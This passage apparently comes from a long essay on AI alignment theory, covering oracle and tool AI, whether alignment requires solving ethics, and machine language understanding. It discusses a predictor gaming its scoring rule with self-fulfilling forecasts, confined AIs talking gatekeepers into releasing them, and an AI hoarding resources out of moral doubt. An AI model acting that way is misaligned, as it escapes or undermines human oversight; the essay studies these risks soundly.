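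Predictors are a harder case, because an accurate forecast can cause the event it describes. Suppose everyone trusts a machine's forecasts of whether a bank will fail this week. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are correct. But if the designer penalises the machine by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, the penalty is 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second. A machine that chose its forecasts to minimise the penalty would publish 99%, and the bank would almost certainly fail, even though the machine had no goal of harming it.

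One remedy is to have the machine occasionally withhold its forecast, at random, and to make every forecast describe what would happen if it were withheld. The published forecast then can't affect the event it is about. Such forecasts become less useful as people come to rely on the machine, because they describe a world without them, and the designer still has to get the machine to interpret the condition literally. But the remedy doesn't require anyone to work out what is good, so an unsafe design can be made considerably safer without solving alignment.

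Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, another researcher in the same circle, made a similar claim about a design that does act. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a "Nanny AI", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch over humanity and delay far more powerful machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that building it could require solving all the problems involved in building a Friendly AI. If so, building a Nanny AI is at least as hard as solving alignment, but alignment might still be easy. Their objection is also a judgment about what the work seems to involve, and it doesn't include a method for turning any working Nanny AI into a Friendly one.

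### Karnofsky's tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part in which he accuses the institute of neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but, as he sees it, isn't trying to maximise any "utility". It finds good routes and displays them, and the driver decides what to do. Karnofsky thought a much more general AI could work the same way. He argued that such an AI would be neither friendly nor unfriendly, and that nobody would need to trap it in a box.

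He had sketched the tool a year earlier in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it, and reports the action with the highest score. Tallinn objected that the step labelled "prediction" conveniently hid the details. He also suggested that it would be trivial to extend such a tool into a general AI.

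Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* reclassified the proposal as a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", a question-answering AI that produces plans and doesn't rewrite itself. He thought Google Maps was a poor guide to such a system because it is much simpler than a human brain. A better comparison might be a winning entry in Netflix's competition to predict film ratings, which blended 107 different algorithms and whose predictions nobody could easily explain. A tool that searched all possible plans would also have to choose which consequences to show its user, since a plan for a whole economy has far too many to list. To make that choice, it would need to know what people care about. Yudkowsky argued that getting the mathematics right for a tool would not be much easier than for an agent, although he didn't deny some difference in safety.

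Tallinn's suggestion begins another reduction. Replacing the line of code that reports the best action with one that carries it out turns a tool into an agent. If every safe tool became an aligned agent in this way, safe tools would be at least as hard to build as aligned agents. But a tool may be safe because its user rejects its bad plans. Suppose that 1 plan in 100 is terrible and that a careful user always spots it. The tool is safe, but the agent made from it would carry out a terrible plan about once in every 100. The reduction therefore works only for tools whose plans would be safe without anyone checking them.

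Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether people could check the AI's plans. Karnofsky's case is strong when users can check a plan as easily as a route on a map. It is much weaker when the system is far more capable than its users, because they may check a plan and still miss what is wrong with it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows about its own plan.

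### Honest but limited answers

All these reductions need a machine that can answer the question about the aligned AI's code, and many useful machines can't. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person, and building one didn't require solving ethics. A general system might answer "I don't know" to the question about the code and still be reliable on most others. Yudkowsky's reduction sets no lower bound on how hard such a system is to build, because its owner can't get an aligned AI by questioning it.

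In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute argued that question-answering AIs would be dangerous but "strictly safer" than general ones, because a confined system can harm people only through what it tells them, while a free one can also act directly. The danger he accepted was that a confined AI might persuade people to release it. In Yudkowsky's "AI-box" experiments, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked a human gatekeeper into releasing him in three of five attempts. Armstrong expected a superintelligent machine to do much better.

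Armstrong also argued that question-answering AIs are easier to build than autonomous ones. If libertarians, communists and Kantians each built an autonomous AI that they regarded as safe, each group would have to give it most of their own values. If they built question-answering AIs, they would all want the same thing, a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. Because values take so much detail to describe, Armstrong estimated that a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a question-answering one, though he warned against taking the estimate too literally.

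Armstrong and Yudkowsky seem to disagree, but their arguments are mostly about different machines. If a machine accurately answers every factual question, a Kantian can ask it for the code of an AI that always does what Kantians would endorse. A communist can do the same for communists, and each gets an aligned AI. Armstrong comes close to accepting this when he says that people who could design a question-answering AI with fully friendly goals could most likely also design a friendly AI that isn't limited to answering questions. His argument that question-answering is easier therefore works best for systems that are limited or not fully trustworthy, where people add other precautions.

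*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses these precautions at greater length. One is to allow the machine only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which slows any attempt to manipulate people. Another is to ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given time, and to check a random sample. The sample is chosen after the machine has answered, so it can't behave well only on the tested questions. If 1,000 sampled answers are all right, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of its answers are wrong. But this works only for questions that people can check, and even a small error rate may be unacceptable if one wrong answer could be disastrous.

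Yudkowsky was lukewarm about how much safety would be gained by limiting an AI to answering questions. In the discussion under *Dreams of Friendliness*, he wrote that he reconsidered the question every year or so because Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, thought the idea might be important. He preferred the name "Friendly Oracle AI" because such a system would still require all the theoretical work.

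A reader who shares his view can still say that the limited machines are too limited to help. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry on a website of explanations about AI alignment and mathematics, describes a machine that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. People might be able to build it, but the entry's writers can't see how to use it to save the world. If every machine capable enough to matter could also answer Yudkowsky's question, his reduction would cover all the machines that matter. Whether they could depends on what machines between a calculator and a perfect answerer can do, and "we can't see how" is an example of the equivocation about methods. The objection may well hold for theorem-checking, but it is much weaker for a system that could, for example, do some of the work of alignment research.

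### Language models that answer and act

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "any Oracle into which you can type" his question must be Friendly AI-complete. Anyone can now type it into a chatbot. The reply will be fluent, and perhaps sensible, but it will not contain the code of an AI that always does the right thing. Language models have shown that a machine's ability to make sense of such an open-ended question can far exceed its ability to answer it, though in 2008 it was natural to assume that a machine with the first ability would have the second. These models answer a huge range of questions usefully, though not always correctly, and nobody had to solve alignment in full to build them, so the reduction doesn't apply to them.

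The hope that question-answering systems would only answer questions has not held up well. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that anyone able to make a good question-answering AI could probably also make a generally capable one. Developers soon connected language models to the internet and wrote programs that repeatedly ask the model what to do next, carry out its answer and tell it what happened. Developers also train models specifically for this kind of work, but the basic step from answering to acting takes very little programming, much as Tallinn suggested.

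Turning a question-answering model into an agent doesn't easily preserve its safety. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to one in every 1,000 questions, and that a person reading its answers catches most of these. If a program instead carries out 1,000 answers in a row with nobody reading them, and the errors are independent, the chance that none of the answers is harmful is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Good behaviour in a chatbot is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent built from it will be safe. We would need a model whose answers were safe every time to turn it into an aligned agent with almost no extra work, as the reduction assumes.

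Some researchers still want to build AI systems that only answer questions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI", which the podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, compared to a weather model that predicts the weather but has no preference about the outcome. Armstrong's comparison suggests that such a system, if developers can build it, would be safer than an agent of similar ability as long as its owners don't add the few lines of code that would make it an agent.

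## What counts as a solution: whether alignment requires solving ethics

The claim that alignment requires solving ethics is a reduction in the right direction for showing that alignment is hard, because it implies that a solution to alignment would contain a solution to ethics or make one easy to get. Philosophers have argued about ethics for some 2,500 years without agreeing, so if the claim is true, alignment looks very hard. But the argument works only if "solving ethics" means the same thing for philosophers and for AI. When people talk about philosophers, the phrase usually means something extremely demanding, while in discussions of AI it may mean something much more modest.

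### Four meanings of "solving ethics"

Suppose a city has 40 empty flats and 300 families who want one, and the council asks an AI system to help choose among them. Someone who says that the designers must first solve ethics might mean that they need any of these:

- a true moral theory, which would imply which families ought to get the flats and explain why;
- reliable moral judgement, the ability to choose well among these families and in whatever cases come up next, with or without a theory;
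- a fair procedure, by which people who disagree about who deserves a flat could still settle on rules that they all accept;
- a method for making philosophical progress, so that someone unsure whether the needs of unborn children should count, for example, could reliably find out.

Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Many people judge well without having a theory. A lottery among the 300 families might be a fair procedure and still give a flat to a family that already owns two.

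A value-aligned AI has reliable moral judgement almost by definition. To pursue what is in fact good, it must choose well in the cases it meets, so its owner gets good choices with no translation needed. But philosophers' long record of disagreement is mostly about theories. Utilitarians and Kantians agree that it is wrong to break a promise for a small gain, but disagree about why, so their failure to settle on a theory is only weak evidence that judging well is hard.

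Getting a true moral theory from a good AI takes an extra step. The AI might choose well without containing any statement of a theory, and we couldn't infer one from its choices alone, because many theories fit any finite list of choices. A very capable AI could perhaps write the theory out on request, but that would depend partly on great skill at philosophy, which a good AI need not have.

If value alignment means pursuing what people would endorse on reflection, the AI needs some way of working out where their reflection would lead, which requires something close to a method for making philosophical progress. If people would still disagree after reflecting, someone has to decide how to combine their views before the AI has a target. A fair procedure for doing this is more like something the designers have to supply.

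An intent-aligned AI doesn't have to supply any of the four. If the councillors want to give the flats to their friends, the AI will try to help them do it.

### Leaving the ethics to the AI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the name "value-loading problem" for the problem of getting a chosen set of values into an AI as its final goals. Human values are too complicated for anyone to write out as a list, and a list would contain its writers' mistakes. Bostrom was therefore interested in "indirect normativity", in which the designers specify a way of finding the values and leave the AI to carry it out. For example, they could give an AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right, and it would have to use its superior intelligence to discover what that is.

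Designers could ask an AI to do what is morally right without knowing what that is, just as you can ask a friend to buy the best book on Peru without knowing which book that is. They would still have to get the AI to interpret "morally right" as they do, and the plan has a problem if there are no facts about what is morally right for the AI to discover.

Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had proposed a plan of this kind that doesn't rely on moral facts. In his first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky then extends the idea to the question "What should the code of a Friendly AI look like?" Fred is a hunter-gatherer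 who has never heard of AI, so a Fred who could answer would be very different from the real one.

The proposal is to have the first powerful AI work out what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were more like the people we wish we were. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement isn't a majority vote, and Yudkowsky suggests that a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He also suggests that the AI should need much more agreement to do something than to prevent something. Suppose our distant future selves would, with 80% probability, value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. This is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a decent reason to stop anyone destroying all the cheesecakes. (By the time he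 published the essay, he already doubted whether these rules belonged in the AI's starting program.)

Yudkowsky had two reasons for not writing moral principles into the AI directly. First, humans have hundreds of drives, and ten commandments would leave most of them out. Even an AI that understood the ten perfectly might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Second, the programmers might be wrong. People in the past accepted slavery, and we may be doing something now that will horrify our descendants as much as slavery horrifies us. An AI with a fixed list of principles would have no way to correct such a mistake, while one that extrapolates our moral growth might find it before we do.

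Yudkowsky's plan doesn't require anyone to solve ethics first, but if it worked, it would supply something like a method for making philosophical progress, because the AI would be working out where our moral thinking is going. If every value-aligned AI had to work this way, value alignment would be at least as hard as building such a method, apart from the little extra work of asking the AI for its conclusions. It is unclear how hard that is. Philosophers have made slow progress in 2,500 years of arguing with one another, but nobody has spent even a small part of that time trying to build a machine that predicts where the arguments lead.

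The programmers still have to make some ethical decisions, namely whose wishes count, which changes to a person count as improvements and how to combine the results. Yudkowsky hoped that a satisfactory starting point would be enough, because the AI could work out what better process people would want and switch to it. He admits that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different final processes. If they do, the programmers' choice of starting point makes an important difference that the AI would never correct.

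Yudkowsky thought that choosing an AI's values was harder than keeping its goals stable while it rewrites its own code, but easier than getting a powerful AI to have any intended goal without killing everyone, which he considered the hardest part. His example of the hardest part is an AI that is trained to make people smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Moral philosophy would not prevent this. Someone can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that alignment is very hard but reject the argument from ethics.

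### Trying to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, avoids most of these questions by using "alignment" only in the intent sense, meaning that the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he says that the alignment problem doesn't include figuring out which thing is right, and he wants a separate name for the alignment problem so that people don't confuse it with "solving philosophy".

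Christiano's example is an assistant who buys apples because she thinks her employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. He counts her as aligned because she is trying to do what her employer wants. Learning about the oranges would make her a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Similarly, an AI could be wrong about ethics, as its operator could, and still be aligned. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he thinks the additional problems it would cover are much less urgent and probably need very different techniques.

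If alignment means this, solving it doesn't answer any of the four versions of ethics, so their difficulty places no lower bound on how hard alignment is. It still involves a little philosophy. Christiano says that the phrase "what H wants", where H is the operator, is even more problematic than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. People want incompatible things, change their minds, and want things they wish they didn't want. Yudkowsky's Fred has a repressed desire to murder a man called Steve and believes that murder is wrong. Fred's assistant would have to treat one of these as what he really wants, and she can't always tell which from his ordinary habits and words. But this is a question about Fred, and a friend who knows him well could answer it without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

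There are two main objections to putting ethics off in this way. The first is that the operator may want something terrible. This is a reason not to rely on intent alignment alone, but it doesn't make intent alignment any harder. The second is that the technical work may not be independent of the choice of values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load in whatever values people choose. Much of AI training rewards a system for getting as high a score as possible. This resembles utilitarianism, which tells people to produce the greatest total happiness, more than it resembles moral theories based on rights, which forbid some actions whatever the total. The methods engineers choose now may therefore make some values easier to load than others. That is a good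 reason for philosophers and engineers to talk to each other early, but it doesn't prove that ethics has to be solved before the technical problem can be.

### Fair principles in place of a true theory

Gabriel himself wants more than intent alignment. He considers six things an AI might align with: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her real interests, and values. He finds a problem with each of the first five. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Intentions can be malicious. Behaviour is compatible with many different sets of preferences, and people who have had hard lives often learn to want very little. A rational and informed person could still want to hurt others. Stealing might be in a person's interest, but she isn't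 entitled to do it.

Gabriel concludes that AI should follow principles, but he denies that anyone has to find the true moral theory first. All the leading theories he knows from Western philosophy either have very counterintuitive implications or leave too many cases open, so none of them is likely to be the whole truth. And even if somebody found the true theory, they probably couldn't persuade everyone else by argument. The political philosopher John Rawls held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. Building one group's theory into a powerful technology would then mean imposing it on everyone else. So Gabriel thinks the problem is to find principles that people can accept as fair while they continue to disagree.

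This replaces a true moral theory with a fair procedure, and Gabriel considers three. One is to look for principles that people from different traditions already support, each for their own reasons. He thinks human rights are the best candidate. But the rights with wide support, such as those against violence, give an AI little guidance on everyday tasks, and the rights that would give more, such as the right to health care, have less support. Another is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Families who didn't know whether they would be rich or poor, or in or out of work, might well want the worst off to get priority for the flats. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and would perhaps want it to benefit the poorest most.

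The last is voting or some other way of adding up opinions, which has a well-known problem. Suppose three councillors are choosing whether to allocate the flats by need, by time on the waiting list, or by lottery. Ann prefers need, then waiting time, then the lottery. Ben prefers waiting time, then the lottery, then need. Carla prefers the lottery, then need, then waiting time. Need beats waiting time by two votes to one, waiting time beats the lottery by two to one, and the lottery beats need by two to one. Whichever rule the council adopts, a majority would prefer another. Gabriel cites theorems that build on this example, which show that every method of turning individual rankings into a consistent common ranking violates some very mild condition of reasonableness.

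A perfectly fair procedure in that sense is therefore impossible. If alignment required one, alignment would be impossible too, as fair elections would be by the same standard. Yet some cities allocate flats much more fairly than others. Gabriel calls a conception of alignment "minimalist" if it requires only that an AI follow some plausible account of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, and "maximalist" if it requires the correct or best values for a whole society or the whole world. Arguments from the difficulty of ethics have some force against maximalist projects but very little against minimalist ones, although Gabriel thinks we may eventually want more than the minimum.

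Even when people agree on principles, somebody also has to judge how to apply them. In 2019 Anna Jobin and her colleagues analysed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness. As Gabriel reports, they also found substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and how to put them into practice. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes a similar point about training. When people use a set of principles to judge which of two AI responses is better, in a substantial share of cases the principles conflict or don't favour either response, so somebody has to judge how to read and rank them. Similarly, a council that has agreed to favour "families in need" still has to decide whether a family in a damp flat is in greater need than a family sleeping at a cousin's house. A fair procedure may therefore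 reduce the number of decisions that depend on reliable moral judgement, but it doesn't remove the need for it.

### Computing the right answer

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) uses complexity theory to study how much computation a machine would need to follow the main kinds of moral theory. He considers consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which judges them by rules and duties; and virtue ethics, which focuses on good character and which he connects with learning.

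He introduces the subject with a salad bar. If you score each ingredient and take everything above a certain score, you quickly make a decent salad, but you may end up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple, which you like separately and hate together. If any combination can taste better or worse than its parts, the obvious way to be sure of the best salad is to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and considering one a second would take 34 years.

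Choosing families has the same structure. If the value of giving a family a flat doesn't depend on who else gets one, the council can score the 300 families and take the top 40. But a flat may be worth more to a woman if the sister she shares childcare with gets one too, or to a family if an elderly neighbour also moves. There are about 10⁵⁰ ways to pick 40 families out of 300, and if the families affect one another in arbitrary ways, no known method always finds the best selection in a reasonable time.

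Stenseke finds difficulties of this kind in most of the problems he examines, including predicting the effects of actions, dealing with agents who respond strategically, and checking whether an action satisfies general rules. Some are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them in every case. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

This result depends on the word "perfect", because the analysis requires a procedure that gives exactly what the theory prescribes in every situation. No human does this, yet we still think some people have good values. An ambulance driver who picks a good route in a few seconds does better than one who is still computing the best route when the patient dies. Stenseke concludes that machines have to trade the quality of a decision against the time it takes to reach it, and he suggests using the results to ask what a moral theory can reasonably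 expect of people.

His results also distinguish having a true moral theory from having reliable moral judgement. People tend to confuse the two, but having one wouldn't supply the other. He takes each theory as given and asks how hard it is to apply. Even if a philosopher proved that consequentialism was true, the council would still not know which of the 10⁵⁰ selections was best, because it would have to predict what happens to 300 families.

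### What agreement with people can show

Nobody has a correct moral theory to give a language model, yet language models often answer ethical questions sensibly. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers to philosophical questions somewhat below those of doctoral students and above those of most undergraduates. This is one reader's impression, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine needs a finished theory before it can say anything sensible about ethics.

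A more systematic test is to give a model and a group of people the same moral dilemmas and compare the answers. This gives some evidence of how reliable the model's moral judgement is, but not of whether anyone has found a true moral theory or a fair procedure. High agreement can also be misleading. For example, with invented numbers, a model might agree with most people on 95 of 100 dilemmas, including all 90 easy ones, such as whether to return a lost wallet. It would then agree on only 5 of the 10 hard ones, about as many as if it had tossed a coin. If people split almost evenly on the hard cases, agreeing with the majority on them doesn't mean much either.

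A model can also agree with people and be wrong. Gabriel points out that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. A model that closely matched the opinions of 1750 would have defended slavery. For value alignment, then, a test of agreement can at best show that a model judges about as well as the people it is compared with. It is better evidence about intent alignment, which concerns what particular people want, but there the model should be compared with its own users, not with a survey average.

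Razeghi adds that, in practice, auditors who check a model on a fixed collection of texts may miss failures that appear only in the responses it writes for users. A model can pick the better of two prepared answers about the sisters and their children, and then overlook the sisters when it writes the list itself. Whether a model that understands human values also acts on them is a further question, which belongs with the evidence on language.

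### The argument from philosophical difficulty

The best-known argument that AI raises the stakes of unsolved philosophy comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency. In outline, Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, reasons like this. A good long-term future seems to depend on getting many philosophical questions right, and these questions are hard for us. Assume that everything else about AI goes well. He could originally think of three ways for the philosophy to go well too:

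1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve "metaphilosophy", meaning that they come to know how philosophical reasoning works as thoroughly as they know how mathematics works. They then build this knowledge into the AI, which solves the problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to do the philosophy.

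Other people later suggested two more:

4. Humanity agrees to halt technological progress after building AI but before settling space, and spends thousands or millions of years reflecting.
5. People build AIs that are "corrigible", meaning that they help their users and accept correction from them. Enough users care about philosophy to solve the problems eventually, the AIs keep those users safe and win them a fair share of resources, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

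Dai thinks each of these is hard to achieve without something going wrong, because of competition, the difficulty of coordinating, and how easily powerful technology could distort people's values. He concludes that we have to hit a smaller target than we might have thought.

This conclusion is about the long-term future. The argument gives no lower bound on the difficulty of intent alignment, because the fifth scenario starts with AIs that are already intent-aligned, or nearly so, and the question is whether that is enough. Dai can be right about philosophy even if intent alignment turns out to be easy. The argument does bear on value alignment if "aligned" means that the AI will bring about what is in fact good over the very long run, but that is a very high standard.

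If each of the five scenarios had only a 15% chance of working, independently of the others, the probability that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Dai's pessimism depends on the scenarios tending to fail together, for the same reasons. Competitive pressure could plausibly cause this because it affects nearly all of them. The difficulty of understanding philosophical reasoning is less likely to, because the fourth scenario gives people a very long time to overcome it.

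A commenter called Shmi objected to Dai's list, saying that claims of the form "there are only N ways" are usually failures of imagination. Dai replied that he had listed only the ways people had thought of, and asked whether it wasn't evidence of real difficulty that all of them looked hard after people had tried for some time. Shmi agreed that it was, and gave the example of gravity. Physicists in the 1950s and 60s had just applied quantum theory to electromagnetism and expected gravity to follow, but half a century later they had made very little progress. Shmi also gave an example that points the other way. Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years because of a mathematical problem in the quantum theory of electromagnetism. Physicists never removed the inconsistency, but the theory became the most precise in physics. Shmi suspected that alignment researchers could likewise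 get far enough without solving all the philosophy.

Another commenter, William_S, asked what standard Dai had in mind. He suggested that solving philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future might not be hard, while solving them well enough for the best future might be very hard or impossible. Dai replied that there was a significant chance that we would get lucky in this way, but that people trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe shouldn't rely on it. One of his reasons for expecting to need more philosophy was that we might be able to influence universes much larger than our own. William_S then accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because we might otherwise lose a great deal of value, but not as a reason to think that a pretty good future was out of reach without much more philosophical progress. I think he was right, because "good" in Dai's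 first premise has to mean something close to "best" for the argument to have its full force.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, had the longest exchange with Dai. Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI, since the people overseeing it could use its help to do the remaining philosophy. Dai objected that somebody might deliberately use AI to corrupt people's values, or that AI might corrupt them by accident, as when its questions to users change what they care about. Shah thought deliberate corruption was largely a policy problem, and that careful overseers could tell a corrigible AI to watch for accidental corruption.

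Dai and Shah disagreed most sharply about whether AI could help with philosophy. Dai argued that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people haven't made much progress on it by the time they build human-level AI, the AI probably won't help much either. Shah replied that if metaphilosophy is too hard for AI, working on it now doesn't change that, and he saw no reason to believe that AI would help only if people had already made a start. Dai answered that the obvious way to get philosophical help from machine learning is to train a system to imitate human philosophers, which he considers risky, and that companies will put more money into technical ability because their customers pay for it. Shah had said he expected AI to be good at technological progress and bad at philosophical progress, as humans are. If anything, he thought the gap might shrink, because people are only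 just capable of philosophy and machines might have more room to improve at it, though he called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong.

### Philosophical assumptions hidden in a design

In a later post, *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai applies a lesson from cryptography to metaethics, the study of what values and moral claims are. As an intern in a company's cryptography department, he had to attack a random number generator that a confident colleague had designed. He broke it quickly, despite having no experience in that kind of work. Cryptographers learn from such episodes not to put their own inventions into products without extensive review. Philosophers, he says, almost never get such a clear refutation, because anyone willing to accept a strange conclusion can keep the theory that implies it. He thinks this leaves them, and alignment researchers who do philosophy,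 too confident.

Dai explains why this might matter for AI in a reply to a reader. If there are objective moral truths, he says, aligning an AI with human values would be pointless, and the AI ought to find and follow those truths instead. But building an AI to do that would be disastrous if there are none. If researchers assume that people can't be wrong about their own values, they may build AIs that never help people think about them, which would be disastrous if people can be wrong. He suspects that many researchers have made such assumptions without noticing.

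"Pointless" seems too strong. An AI that follows human wishes in a world with objective moral truths would be as good as its users' moral views, which may be bad in places but aren't worthless, and it could help them look for those truths. Still, the example shows that a design choice can commit people to a philosophical position. It gives more direct support than the 2019 argument to the claim that alignment depends on ethics, because the dependence is part of the design.

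Designers may not need to find out which position is correct. Dai first advises looking for designs that don't depend on controversial philosophy, and explaining why the result would be good or at least acceptable under each plausible position. Such a design would solve alignment while leaving metaethics open. Dai thinks this may turn out to be hard or impossible, in which case he wants researchers to say so clearly to company leaders and governments, and he also recommends supporting a pause in AI development. Some readers doubted the analogy with cryptography, because software engineers can use standard methods that experts have failed to break, and metaethics has no such standard theory. Dai answered that people easily become overconfident in both fields. He had already said in a footnote that he was warning against acting on new theories in high-stakes projects, not against inventing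 them.

He has since argued that alignment and philosophical competence may conflict. A competent philosopher today should be unsure what values are, and should therefore give some weight to positions on which serving human wishes is not always right, such as the view that there are objective moral truths which many humans get wrong. An AI that reasoned equally well would have the same doubts, and if its beliefs influenced its behaviour, it couldn't be completely committed to doing what people want. It might prefer to gather resources and keep its options open until it had worked out what was right. Training it to be aligned might then damage its philosophical reasoning or teach it to hide its doubts.

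The contestable step is the one from doubt to disloyalty. A nurse can be unsure whether morality is objective and still do what her patients ask, because hardly any of the positions she takes seriously would require her to do otherwise. "Completely committed" is again a demand for perfection. But a small doubt could matter more often for an AI with far more power than a nurse, and nobody knows how such an AI would resolve it. One reply is that developers could have one system do philosophical research without ever acting on it, and another follow instructions without any philosophical ambitions. This would limit the conflict if developers kept the two apart, though the second system's users would still have to decide what to do with the first system's conclusions.

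### Whether AI could do the philosophy

How much any of this matters depends on whether AI can make philosophical progress and whether people could recognize it. Dai says in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which may take at least several decades, judging by how fast human philosophers have worked in comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* doubted that metaphilosophy is a well-defined problem, objecting that the concept is so broad that you reach it by thinking hard enough about anything.

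Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful and gives about 60% odds that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He argues mainly by analogy with humans, who know things that no experiment can check, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago complete with false memories. Evolution never selected for philosophical ability, which came along with general intelligence. Developers could aim for it directly, so he expects AI to eventually do better than we do. He adds that progress might be fast because philosophy needs no laboratory.

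He describes two ways to do this. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of these AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people usually being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. The second plan, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several very capable AIs with different habits of reasoning, for example giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. Developers would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the AIs that did best the philosophical questions.

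He acknowledges the weak points. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, so the ladder might lead to different places depending on where it started. In Shulman's plan, the habits that succeed at forecasting might be the wrong ones for ethics, where success may depend on starting with the right intuitions. On a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, the host Fin Moorhouse also doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. The first rung matters most, because if the human graders can't distinguish a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, an ability Dai thinks we lack, they may promote the more persuasive AI, and every later generation will inherit their mistake.

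Moorhouse has also interviewed Dai for Forethought, and they discussed whether a good future needs philosophers to converge or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions would be enough, people could manage with Gabriel's fair procedure and leave both the true moral theory and the method for finding it until later. An intent-aligned AI would then be useful before anyone had solved ethics, since the people running those institutions could ask it for help and ignore its advice when they disagreed.

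## Whether the other problem is still hard: understanding human language

For decades, many AI researchers expected machines to understand human language only once they could do nearly everything else people can do. Instead, language models learned most of this skill while still poor at many other things. People who had connected language understanding with alignment have argued ever since about what this changes.

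### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist, was one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation, but he lost faith in its main goal. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he tried to show that no computer would ever translate well without human help. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

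Readers see at once that the pen holding the toy box is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A translator working into French has to choose between *parc* and *stylo*. The grammar allows either, so the translator has to know roughly how big these things are. Bar-Hillel thought that no existing or imaginable program could make this choice. He expected the reply that engineers could give the machine an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he called the idea "utterly chimerical", because people know or can work out endlessly many facts.

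Bar-Hillel's argument is a reduction. A machine that translates well must contain, in some usable form, information about how big toy boxes are, so translation is at least as hard as giving a machine a great deal of everyday knowledge. The reduction has held up, but he was wrong to conclude that nobody could give a machine that much knowledge, because he considered only people writing the facts down. Language models instead pick up the facts while learning to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and current models translate his story without difficulty.

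### A test made of pronouns

Half a century later, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that relied on the same kind of knowledge. He developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), and named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in the 1970s. In one question, the test taker must say what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy, but if we replace "big" with "small", it becomes the suitcase.

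Every question in the test belongs to a pair like this. A program that only noticed which noun usually goes with "fit" would give the same answer to both versions, so it would get only one of them right, which is no better than chance. The designers also looked for questions that people find obvious but that programs couldn't easily answer from statistics about large text collections. Levesque's boldest claim was that anything that answered a series of such questions correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense in which people think.

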